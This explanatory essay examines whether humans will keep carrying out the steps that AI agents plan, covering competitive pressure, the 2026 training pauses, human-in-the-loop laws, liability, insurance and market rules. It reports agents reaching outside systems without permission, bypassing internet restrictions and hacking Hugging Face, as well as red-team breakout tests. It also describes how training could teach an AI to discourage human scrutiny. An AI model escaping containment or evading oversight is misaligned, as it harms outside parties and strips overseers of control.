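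Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, compares the process to evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection needs only variety, copying and differences in success. Suppose that firms run by agents make 10% of an industry's sales and grow by 10% a year, while firms with human executors make the other 90% and grow by 2%. After 29 years the firms run by agents will make half the sales, even if no manager changes their mind about using human executors. If managers copy the fastest-growing firms, the shift will happen sooner. Nobody has to want this outcome, but the argument assumes that agents give firms a lasting advantage. If the difference in growth were one percentage point instead of eight, the shift would take more than 200 years.

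Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a slower and less one-sided change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of AI methods from their adoption. They argue that adoption takes decades because organisations have to change how they work, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They expect controlling AI to become a growing share of human work. They also think the market often rewards control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. One of their examples is self-driving cars, where Waymo has outlasted competitors with worse safety records.

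Waymo, however, is the best example of a market rewarding control, and it removed the driver. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, most of the control is exercised by reviewers or by engineers who set limits beforehand. They could be right about human control, and the executors could still disappear. The two sides disagree much more about whether people will stay in charge than about whether people will carry out the steps.

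Adoption so far partly supports both views. Large companies were expanding their use of agents in 2026 while the share that saw any effect on earnings did not change, as the slow view would predict. But where agents work well, as in programming, people handed over most of the execution within about two years.

Some people in the industry say they have experienced this erosion themselves. *Being Against Handoverism*, a December 2026 post by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who wrote that organisations converge on "giving more of oneself" to AI whatever their original goal. It also quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who said that some people in Silicon Valley want an outside force to stop them but feel they can't stop on their own. That feeling fits the two-firm game, but these are impressions from a few people, and helplessness can also be a convenient excuse.

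Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI worse, but that his company has tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. He gives an example in a later essay, which thezvi quotes at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. In the game, skilled employees would play the part of the customers who pay extra. thezvi replies that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build powerful AI faster, which is a bad exchange if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

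### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their AI work in the second half of 2026, after agents in training or testing reached outside systems without permission. They should not have been able to do this if competition left companies no choice.

OpenAI's September pause was the broader one. The company said it would stop all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*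 (2026) adds that OpenAI now barred internet access during training and announced the restart only on 23 October.

Anthropic had suspended some of its reinforcement learning by the start of September. It had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). The suspension covered its higher-risk training environments and some security tests of unreleased models, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing, cited in UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for over a month*.

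On 30 November Amodei announced a second delay. Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, Anthropic gave up as much progress by delaying six weeks as it would have by delaying twelve weeks a year earlier.

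These decisions are some evidence against the bleakest reading of the game. The companies had direct reasons to stop, since an agent that breaks into someone else's computers creates trouble for the company that built it. This trouble is the large F that lets a firm hold out, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) presents Anthropic's September pause as following its rival's example. But both companies had had similar incidents, so each might have paused without the other.

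None of the pauses returned work to human executors. OpenAI kept its agents and strengthened their containment. Its closest step to an artifact-only arrangement was cutting off internet access during training. Anthropic delayed a future model while its existing agents kept working for customers. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Giving up eleven days of training is also a much smaller sacrifice than permanently requiring people to carry out every step.

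It is hard to say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. The company warned investors in a filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches. Yet its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because Anthropic was joining a set of global indexes, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, though they evidently didn't see it as a disaster.

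Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, so outsiders can't confirm that the company moved it. This makes the delay a weaker example to rivals, who would have to take a competitor's word for it before slowing down in return. Firms that meet repeatedly can restrain each other only if they can see what the others do. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, which would partly solve this problem.

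States have a larger margin than firms, but they also have a greater fear of losing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping AI development altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months, and a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this lead is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so the United States should pause at once and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he thinks American companies should resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

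## Can the law reserve an act for a human being?

A law could end the race between the two kettle chains by requiring both to keep people carrying out their AI's plans. Neither could then win customers by removing those people. Many laws already keep people involved in work that machines could do, but most require a person to decide or supervise and don't specify who must perform the act.

A law may require human oversight of an act or reserve the act for a human. The difference shows when an employee reads an AI's proposal, agrees with it and presses a button, and software does everything else. If this is legal, the law requires only oversight and permits AI agents to act. If it is illegal because a person had to do the rest, the law reserves the act for a human.

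### Laws about decisions

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), contains an oversight rule. Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the law's formal title, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Suppose the retailer sells kettles on credit and its AI recommends turning a customer down. An employee has to consider the case, but software can then reject the application and send the letter. Most of what the retailer's AI plans, such as stock orders, involves no such decision about anyone.

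Even the decision can sometimes be automated. Article 22 allows this if it is necessary for a contract, another law authorises it or the customer explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the customer can demand that a person step in, but perhaps only after being refused.

Having a person carry out the decision would not satisfy Article 22 either. If a clerk sends out refusals that software has chosen, the decision is still automated. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

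Article 22 may change because the European Commission proposed weakening it. However, the campaign network EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early compromise draft among EU governments left the proposal out. The governments agreed their position on the wider reform in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still have to settle the final law with the European Parliament.

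The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. A stop button is useful only if the system is already doing something, and oversight must also suit the system's "level of autonomy", so the drafters evidently expected some systems to act by themselves.

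The strictest part of Article 14 covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can exempt the police and border authorities. Software may then carry out the action itself, such as locking a door. These duties begin in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

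California's new law on dismissals is also an oversight rule. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, they must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". Once that person has done so, software can email the dismissal notice and close the employee's accounts.

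Corroborating is harder than approving, because the manager has to check the recommendation against evidence. But that evidence may be the same data the software used, so a manager may corroborate a dismissal from the faulty attendance log that led the software to recommend it. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) reports that a broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring and promotion. The final law does not define "primarily relies", according to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), and a union contract can waive the law altogether.

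The fine is $500 per violation. If a proper investigation costs $200 in a manager's time, the fine alone justifies investigating only when the chance of getting caught for not doing so is above 40%. Employers may also face court orders and legal fees. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the system.

Two other California laws from the same package protect professional judgement. One bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace it, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports that the other stops lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work" such as drafting briefs. The rule for lawyers comes closer to reserving the work for humans, but because of the word "fully", a lawyer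 could still have AI write a draft and edit it lightly.

### Human lecturers

California reserves some jobs for people. Under a 2026 law, the instructor of record for a course at California State University "shall be a person", as quoted by CalMatters. The state's federation of unions and the union representing the university's 29,000 academic staff sponsored the bill, according to *Cervantes' Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*, from the Office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes. California had already passed similar laws for its community colleges in 2024 and 2025. Inside Higher Ed reported that the legislature passed the 2024 bill unanimously.

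These laws met little resistance, perhaps because they cost little. KALW's *New bill would halt AI from replacing Cal State professors* (2026) reports that there had been few attempts to replace the university's lecturers with AI, although the university had signed a $17 million contract with OpenAI. Nobody yet knows whether the law would survive if replacing lecturers saved a lot of money.

The law also reserves the post rather than each act of teaching. The California Legislature's analysis *SB 928* (2026) notes that staff may still use AI to assist them. A lecturer could therefore hold the post while reading out lessons an AI wrote and passing on its comments on students' essays.

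### Pilots and train crews

American regulations require at least two pilots on an airliner. In the 1950s, the cockpit crew could also include a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Better equipment took over their work. Pilots' unions fought to keep a third person in the cockpit, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new jets safely.

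Manufacturers now want to reduce the crew again. In 2017 Airbus and Dassault asked the EU's aviation safety agency to study flights with one pilot. Airbus said that year that the technology would be ready in some of its aircraft by 2025. It also worked with the airline Cathay Pacific on long flights where one pilot would be alone in the cockpit most of the time. Supporters point to pilot shortages and savings on wages and training, while unions call the idea a gamble with safety. In June 2025 the agency concluded that nobody could yet show that flying with one pilot was as safe as flying with two. Realtid's *En pilot i cockpit* reports that this conclusion covered both leaving one pilot alone for part of a flight and having only one on board.

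Passengers barely notice what the second pilot costs. If the pilot costs the airline $200 an hour and the plane carries 160 people, each passenger pays $1.25 an hour.

Regulators can also restore a requirement for human crew after a long exception. For 40 years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let some pilots fly alone in certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two pilots. Roughly 1,250 aircraft were affected, according to Comoglio's *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (2026). In September 2026 the FAA announced an end to these exemptions. It had found incomplete and falsified records, and 13 of 14 holders of one type of exemption had already lost it or failed to get an extension, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026).

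The FAA also found that on single-pilot flights, these jets had accidents about twice as often as a group of mostly smaller Citations. This is weaker evidence for a second pilot than it may seem, because it compares different aircraft rather than one pilot with two.

Railway firemen kept their jobs after the work they were hired for had disappeared. Steam locomotives needed a fireman to tend the fire. Diesel locomotives didn't, but union contracts and state laws kept many firemen on board, and their unions argued that a second person keeping watch made trains safer. Railway companies said they were paying people for nothing. In 1963 Congress sent the dispute to arbitrators, who allowed the companies to eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs on freight and yard locomotives.

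American railways and unions argue over whether a freight train needs a conductor as well as a driver. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed requiring two-person crews in 2016 and withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying it had no reliable evidence that one-person crews were less safe. Under a new president, the agency adopted a two-person rule in 2024, with exceptions, and railways challenged it in court.

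In 2019 the railway regulator dropped its rule on two-person crews because nobody had shown that a one-person crew was more dangerous. Europe's aviation regulator still requires two pilots because there is no proof that flying with one is equally safe. A law that reserves an act for a human is therefore much more secure if the company that wants to remove the person has to show that doing so is safe.

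### Petrol pumps and docks

A law that reserves an act for a person can last even after its original safety reason has weakened. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own cars since 1949. The stated reason was fire safety, but station owners also wanted to stop a self-service rival from undercutting them. Drivers in almost every other state now fill their own tanks without much trouble. In a 2022 poll by Rutgers University, 73% of New Jersey residents preferred to have someone else pump their gas.

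Oregon adopted a similar ban in 1951 and gave it up in stages. It first let drivers in rural counties pump their own fuel, because stations there struggled to find staff at night. It suspended the ban elsewhere during the pandemic and periods of extreme heat. In 2023 it allowed self-service throughout the state, though stations in the larger counties must keep attendants at half of their pumps. Each exception gave more drivers practice at pumping fuel and made the danger less believable.

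The economists Ronald Johnson and Charles Romeo estimated in 2000 that the two states' bans added about three to five cents to the price of a gallon. Few drivers would campaign against the bans to save 36 to 60 cents on a 12-gallon tank.

Dockworkers have protected their work through contracts. On the East and Gulf coasts of the United States, the International Longshoremen's Association won a clause in 2018 that bans fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as machinery that works without any human interaction. After a three-day strike in October 2024, the union kept the ban in a new contract that runs until September 2030. The clause still allows a crane that does most of the lifting itself while an operator in an office finishes the job.

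The west-coast dockworkers' union has instead sold some of its protection. In 1960 it accepted labour-saving machines in return for about $5 million a year for its members' pensions and job security. In 2008 it gave employers the right to automate terminals, and several in Los Angeles and Long Beach have done so. Such a deal can be good for existing workers, but it doesn't keep people in the role for other people's safety, because the workers can agree to automation once the employer offers enough.

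### Driverless vehicles and prescriptions

Driverless taxis already carry passengers where the law permits it, so reserving taxi driving for people in those places would mean bringing human drivers back. Driverless heavy trucks came later, so the Teamsters, the union that represents many American truck drivers, had time to act before they arrived. In 2023, California's legislature passed a bill to require a trained person in every self-driving truck above 10,000 pounds. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that regulators already had enough power, and he vetoed a similar bill in 2024. In 2025, a member of Congress introduced a bill to let driverless trucks cross state lines with nobody on board, regardless of state law.

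Even a rule that requires a person in the cab might not require them to drive. In 2025 the company Aurora began sending trucks between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put someone back in the seat at the truck manufacturer's request. That person could see the road and might have helped in an emergency, but the software continued to drive.

A doctor may spend ten minutes deciding on a medicine and only a few seconds signing the prescription, but a pharmacist can't legally dispense it without authorisation from a licensed professional. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial that lets an AI system from Doctronic renew some prescriptions by itself. The trial covers about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions and excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system can renew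 prescriptions in that class without a doctor.

Utah did this through a programme that can suspend particular rules for companies testing AI, so it did not have to repeal its medical laws. An exemption can therefore end a law's reservation of an act for humans, with much less public argument than a repeal would cause.

The 250 reviews give limited protection. If the doctors find no serious errors among them, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, because a system with that rate would make no serious errors in 250 cases about 5% of the time. At a million renewals, 1.2% would mean 12,000 serious errors. The real rate may be far lower, and a fair trial would also have to count the harm to patients who run out of medicine because they can't reach a doctor.

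### What the surviving rules have in common

The table compares four reserved acts that have lasted with an ordinary piece of office work.

| Act | Can outsiders see who does it? | Does it need a licence? | Who defends it? | Can the work go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying an airliner | Yes | Yes | Pilots' unions | Rarely |
| Filling a car in New Jersey | Yes | No | Station owners and many drivers | Only if drivers leave the state |
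| Moving containers on the US east coast | Yes | No | Dockworkers' union | Partly, through other ports |
| Prescribing medicine | Through the signature | Yes | Medical associations | Rarely |
| Running an AI's script in an office | No | No | Usually nobody | Yes, within minutes |

No single feature decides whether such a rule lasts. New Jersey's rule has lasted although its attendants have no professional licence, while the railway firemen lost their jobs although they had a union and no foreign competitors. These are well-known cases, not a representative sample, so they can't show how often such rules fail. Where the act is visible, a passenger or a competitor can report a violation, and an organised group has a reason to pursue it. A state can also impose the rule without sending business to another country if the work can't move abroad.

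Most computer work has none of these advantages. The kettle manufacturer cannot tell whether a buyer or an agent clicked the button to place an order on its website. Peterffy's engineers satisfied Nasdaq's keyboard rule with a machine that typed. A bank could demand a fingerprint for each payment, which would be harder to automate, but the fingerprint would prove only that somebody was present. If one country required a human to release every program, a software company could move that step abroad and still serve the same customers.

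Some computer work is closer to medicine. In American federal courts, a lawyer has to sign each document they file for a client. The lawyer can lose their licence, the court knows their name, and a foreign firm can't easily take over the case. Even so, in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer signed a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. He had not checked his colleague's research. The signature requirement let the judge fine the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, but it did not stop the false citations from reaching him.

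### From executor to clicker

Suppose a law says that only a person may place an order with a manufacturer. At first, a retailer's buyer handles 20 AI-written orders a day and has 24 minutes for each. The buyer calls the factory, checks the quantity and sometimes finds a better price. Then the AI improves until only one order in 2,000 has a serious fault. At 20 orders a day, the buyer will find about one fault every 100 working days, and careful checking begins to look like a waste of time.

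The retailer then gives the buyer 400 orders a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. The buyer no longer calls anyone, and soon just opens each order and clicks "send". The retailer has obeyed the law throughout, but the buyer has become a nominal executor. The retailer also has less reason to campaign against the law, since the labour cost of each order has fallen by 95%. A reservation may survive for decades in this form without giving much protection.

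The buyer's ability to notice a fault may decline as well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that heavy use of agents weakens the attention and skill that people need to supervise them. Users who must approve step after step develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. They judge an answer by how fluent it sounds or whether it has citations, and experienced programmers may assume that an agent will do what its plan describes. Like Branwen, Mitchell et al. warn that people who stop practising a task lose the skill to correct the machine, and they add that beginners may never learn the task.

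Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. A tired user approves a confident summary without checking it. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of good work, training will reward the AI for producing more summaries that are easy to approve. The AI could learn to discourage scrutiny without anyone intending it.

They base their paper's argument on other people's research and do not measure how quickly a particular group of users declines. Some of the evidence is preliminary, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, and some comes from users' own accounts. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, but reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a long plan while an agent carries it out.

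They also write about people who oversee agents, so their conclusions only partly apply to executors. A buyer who clicks "send" 400 times a day has nearly the same job as someone who clicks "approve", and will probably lose attention and skill in the same way, but a buyer who still telephones factories keeps practising the work. A law that reserves an act protects people's skill only if the act still requires some.

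Several of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose could help keep a reservation real. An employee could write down their own decision before seeing the AI's, or regularly do some of the work without AI. A company could also plant known errors. If the retailer slipped 50 wrong orders into the buyer's queue over a few months and the buyer stopped 45, the buyer would clearly still be reading them. If the buyer stopped three, the buyer would be a nominal executor. But planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and employees may learn to spot the planted errors while missing the real ones. All of these remedies also slow down a step that the retailer has strong reasons to speed up.

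## Can policy take away the reward for letting AI act directly?

A government can make removing executors less profitable without ordering firms to keep them. In the game between the two kettle chains, the first chain to remove its executors raises its yearly earnings from $10 million to $14 million, and a chain that follows its rival raises them from $4 million to $7 million. A yearly charge on removing executors reduces both gains.

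| Yearly charge | Gain from moving first | Gain from following | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $3 million | Both remove their executors |
| $3.5 million | $0.5 million | −$0.5 million | Only one removes them |
| $5 million | −$1 million | −$2 million | Both keep them |

Only a charge above $4 million makes keeping the executors the better choice whatever the rival does.

The fine needed also depends on how often offenders are caught. If inspectors catch one offender in ten each year, the fine has to exceed $40 million. If they catch one in thirty, it has to exceed $120 million, which is more than the chain's whole value of $100 million, so no fine the chain could pay would be enough.

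Foreign rivals can also undermine the scheme. If a foreign chain pays no charge, it removes its executors and earns $14 million, while the home chain keeps its executors and earns $4 million. Without the charge, the home chain could have removed its executors too and earned $7 million. A government could charge both chains on their sales to its residents, but it would have to find out whether the foreign chain still uses executors.

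### Liability for what agents do

Liability law already makes firms pay for some of the harm they cause. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Once most shops let AI agents place orders, a court probably won't consider it careless. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm even if it was careful.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, wants stricter liability alongside safety standards and hard limits on computing power. *Keep The Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes the strictest liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer could then reduce its liability by making its system less autonomous, which comes close to rewarding the artifact-only arrangement.

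Suppose a chain's agents would cause outsiders $5 million of harm a year and its human executors would cause $3 million. If each chain is strictly liable for harm caused by either, removing the executors adds only $2 million to its liability, and both chains remove them. If strict liability covers only harm caused by agents, and victims of human error usually recover nothing, removing the executors adds $5 million, and both chains keep them. The second rule is hard to justify for everyday mistakes, since a clerk's typing error hurts its victim as much as an agent's would. It makes more sense for disasters so large that no firm could pay for them.

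An essay in Noema argues that American law should treat the development of frontier AI as "abnormally dangerous", like blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals. The category covers uncommon activities that create large risks even when people are careful. Training the most powerful models might qualify, but a shop's use of an AI agent to place orders hardly would, especially since such agents will soon be common.

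Product law has also become less strict. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that in 1998 an influential guide for American judges replaced strict liability for badly designed products with a test closer to negligence. The test weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. A victim could argue that an ordering system would have been safer if it had left payments to a person, but the court would then have to consider the cost of employing that person.

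Liability has a clear advantage over a fixed charge because the damages a firm expects to pay fall as its agents become safer. Firms would then replace people at about the time people stopped preventing much harm. But liability works badly for a disaster that bankrupts the firm, and victims may collect nothing from a foreign company with no property in their country.

### Why insurers matter

Compulsory insurance could make owners account for losses that bankruptcy would otherwise let them escape. The owners of the $100 million kettle chain can lose only what the chain is worth, so they treat a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster as costing them $1 million a year. If the law made them insure against the full loss, the premium would be at least $10 million a year, far above the $4 million needed to take away the reward for letting AI act directly. The insurer would also have a reason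 to check who carries out the AI's plans.

But many insurers would rather not cover AI at all. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes the standard policy wording that most American commercial insurers use, published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. WR Berkley's wording would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately. In *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) warned insurance brokers that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients hadn't checked their cover. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real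 confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

An insurance exclusion works like a charge, since the firm has to bear the loss itself. But it often fails to distinguish between AI that acts directly and AI that only advises. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* notes that the exclusions can apply to harm from an AI-generated instruction or recommendation. A retailer whose staff carry out every step of an AI's plan could therefore lose its cover just as a retailer that lets an AI act directly would, in which case keeping those staff would save it nothing on insurance.

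Insurers have a reason to distinguish firms that let AI act directly from firms where people carry out its plans. AI Central cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 or $500 million at one company. They fear a fault in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once. If people at thousands of firms carry out the model's plans, some of them will probably notice the fault and warn the others. That could justify a lower premium for firms that keep people in this role, though people fail in it too. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million after employees approved a transfer during a video call with deepfakes of their colleagues.

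Some insurers do sell cover for agents. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that the broker Founder Shield can extend a policy, for a price, to cover losses when an AI orders too much stock. Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests a client's models first and refuses to cover anything involving medical diagnosis. A commercial property firm tried to insure its agent as an ordinary employee and had to buy a special policy instead. Premiums could add a real cost to letting agents act, but insurers will set them to cover expected claims, which may come to much less than $4 million.

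Cyber insurance has changed less. According to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), few cyber policies yet exclude the kind of attack OpenAI's agents made on the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The victim's policy may therefore pay, while the policy of the agents' operator may not. The operator would then have to pay for the damage itself if the victim or its insurer can prove it was at fault. A charge on agents that act directly should have the same effect.

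### Market rules that make speed worthless

A regulator can also remove the reward for speed. If a firm gains nothing by acting 55 minutes sooner, its only reason to let an AI agent act directly is that the agent costs less.

In share trading, the frequent batch auction takes away the reward for letting AI act directly. In an ordinary market, the exchange handles orders one at a time as they arrive. Suppose a dealer is offering 100 shares at $100.01 each when news raises their value to $101 each. The dealer tries to withdraw the offer while ten fast firms try to accept it. If all eleven are equally fast, one of the ten reaches the exchange first about 91% of the time and makes $99 at the dealer's expense.

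In a batch auction, the exchange divides the day into intervals of, say, a tenth of a second. During each interval, it collects orders and lets traders change or cancel theirs. When the interval ends, it finds the price at which supply meets demand and makes every trade at that price. Buyers who offered more get their shares first, and unfilled orders wait for the next auction. The dealer now usually has time to cancel its offer. If the offer is still there, the ten firms can win the shares only by outbidding each other, which pushes the price towards $101, and the dealer gets the money.

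Speed still matters if news arrives just before an auction ends. For two traders who need d₁ and d₂ to react, with d₂ the longer, the share of news on which only the faster one reaches the next auction is

(d₂ − d₁) / T

where T is the length of the interval. An advantage of a tenth of a millisecond then counts for 0.1% of news when T is a tenth of a second. Budish and colleagues told the American futures regulator that batching should also make markets deeper and therefore less prone to small flash crashes.

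Neither this proposal nor existing "speed bumps" would bring back human traders. A tenth of a second is half the time a person needs to react to a flash on a screen. The American exchange IEX delays orders by 350 millionths of a second with a coil of cable, which protects some of its customers from faster traders but is over 500 times shorter than a person's reaction time. NYSE American copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019. Taiwan's stock exchange held an auction every five seconds until March 2020, when it changed to continuous trading like other large markets. According to a16z crypto's summary of a talk by Budish, exchanges may have little reason to end the race because they make their money from selling data and speed.

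A shop needs a much longer interval between price changes. The retailer's staff take 60 minutes to change a price, and an agent takes five. If online shops could change prices only on the hour, the agent's 55-minute lead would still matter for 92% of news (55/60). Allowing changes only at midnight would cut that to under 4%.

Petrol stations in Western Australia have followed such a rule since 2001. They must report the next day's price by the afternoon and keep it for 24 hours. The rule is easy to enforce because anyone can see a price change, and it also binds foreign-owned stations. But Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, found that stations in Perth, the state capital, learned to raise prices together, so drivers may pay more because the market is slower. A kettle manufacturer could make a similar change without a law by collecting orders until five o'clock and giving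 its open production slot to the highest bidder.

### Limiting what agents can reach

If an AI agent cannot log in to a website, a person has to use the site for it. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site. In practice, agents would identify themselves in the user-agent string, a short text that describes a browser to a website. The start-up Perplexity sells a browser, Comet, with an assistant that can log in to a customer's account and buy things. Amazon complained that it could not distinguish this assistant from a human customer, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

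Amazon sued Perplexity under anti-hacking laws in November 2025, and in March 2026 a judge temporarily barred the assistant from customers' accounts. An appeals court lifted the ban in August. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) that the assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for moving around the site, and that Perplexity's computers never contact Amazon's. The federal law punishes "whoever" gains access without permission. The court held that "whoever" means a person or company and that the assistant is only a tool, so the customer is the one accessing Amazon's computers. Smith added that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for helping.

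The court limited its ruling to anti-hacking law and the facts before it. It did not decide whether Perplexity would have to pay for harm the assistant causes, and it left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms for customers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused in September to change the result.

On this reading, the law treats a customer who lets an agent shop as having done the shopping, so anti-hacking law gives no reason to prefer that a person place the order. Amazon can still close the accounts of people who break its terms, if it can detect them. But a shop's interests differ from the public's, and its ban may just replace a rival's agent with its own. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025, and Perplexity says Amazon objects because agents "don’t have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The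 Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

Payments are easier to control, because they pass through licensed banks that keep records. European rules already require customers to confirm many online payments with two proofs of identity, such as a password and a fingerprint. The rules exempt small sums and later payments under an agreement the customer has already confirmed, so one confirmation can cover many automatic payments. A bank could require a new confirmation for every payment above $10,000. It would also need a limit on the daily total, or the agent could split $20,000 into forty payments of $500. Such limits cap the damage an agent can do, but they also make people less necessary for payments below the limit.

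### Monitoring, public contracts and taxes

A regulator could watch the public registries of agent tools, which Stein used to count servers that can make payments. This would be cheap and would quickly show whether agents were gaining access to prescriptions, for example, but it would miss tools that companies build privately. Banks could fill part of that gap by reporting how many payments agents start, if agents were required to identify themselves. Monitoring imposes no charge on anyone, but the other policies can't work without it.

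A government could also require its suppliers to have people carry out certain steps and to let auditors check. The rule would cover foreign suppliers, and a supplier that broke it would lose the contract. In the kettle game, the public contract would have to earn a chain that keeps its executors more than $4 million a year in profit. Even then, a supplier might use people only for the government's orders and agents for everyone else's. The American government has mostly used its buying power in the opposite direction, for example by telling agencies to drop AI companies that restrict how it uses their systems.

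A tax on each task an AI carries out would be the most direct charge. In the study by Wang and colleagues, an agent saved $22.40 a task, so a tax of $23 would have cancelled the saving. But the tax office would have to define a task, and the retailer could count a script that changes nine hundred prices as one task. Computing power is easier to measure, but taxing it would also penalise an AI that only writes plans.

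A subsidy of more than $4 million a year for each chain would also make both keep their executors, and it would help the home chain survive against a foreign rival. But it would cost taxpayers over $8 million a year, and each chain could collect it by paying a few people to click "send".

### What developers and states have agreed

Developers have promised to inspect and slow their work, but not to keep their AI from acting directly. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for independent evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An evaluator with an employee's access could see which accounts and tools a company's agents use, so the pledge could help verify a later agreement.

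The White House accord of 29 September goes no further. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to press accounts of the signing. The accord is voluntary, and a company could comply with all of it and still let its agents carry out every plan.
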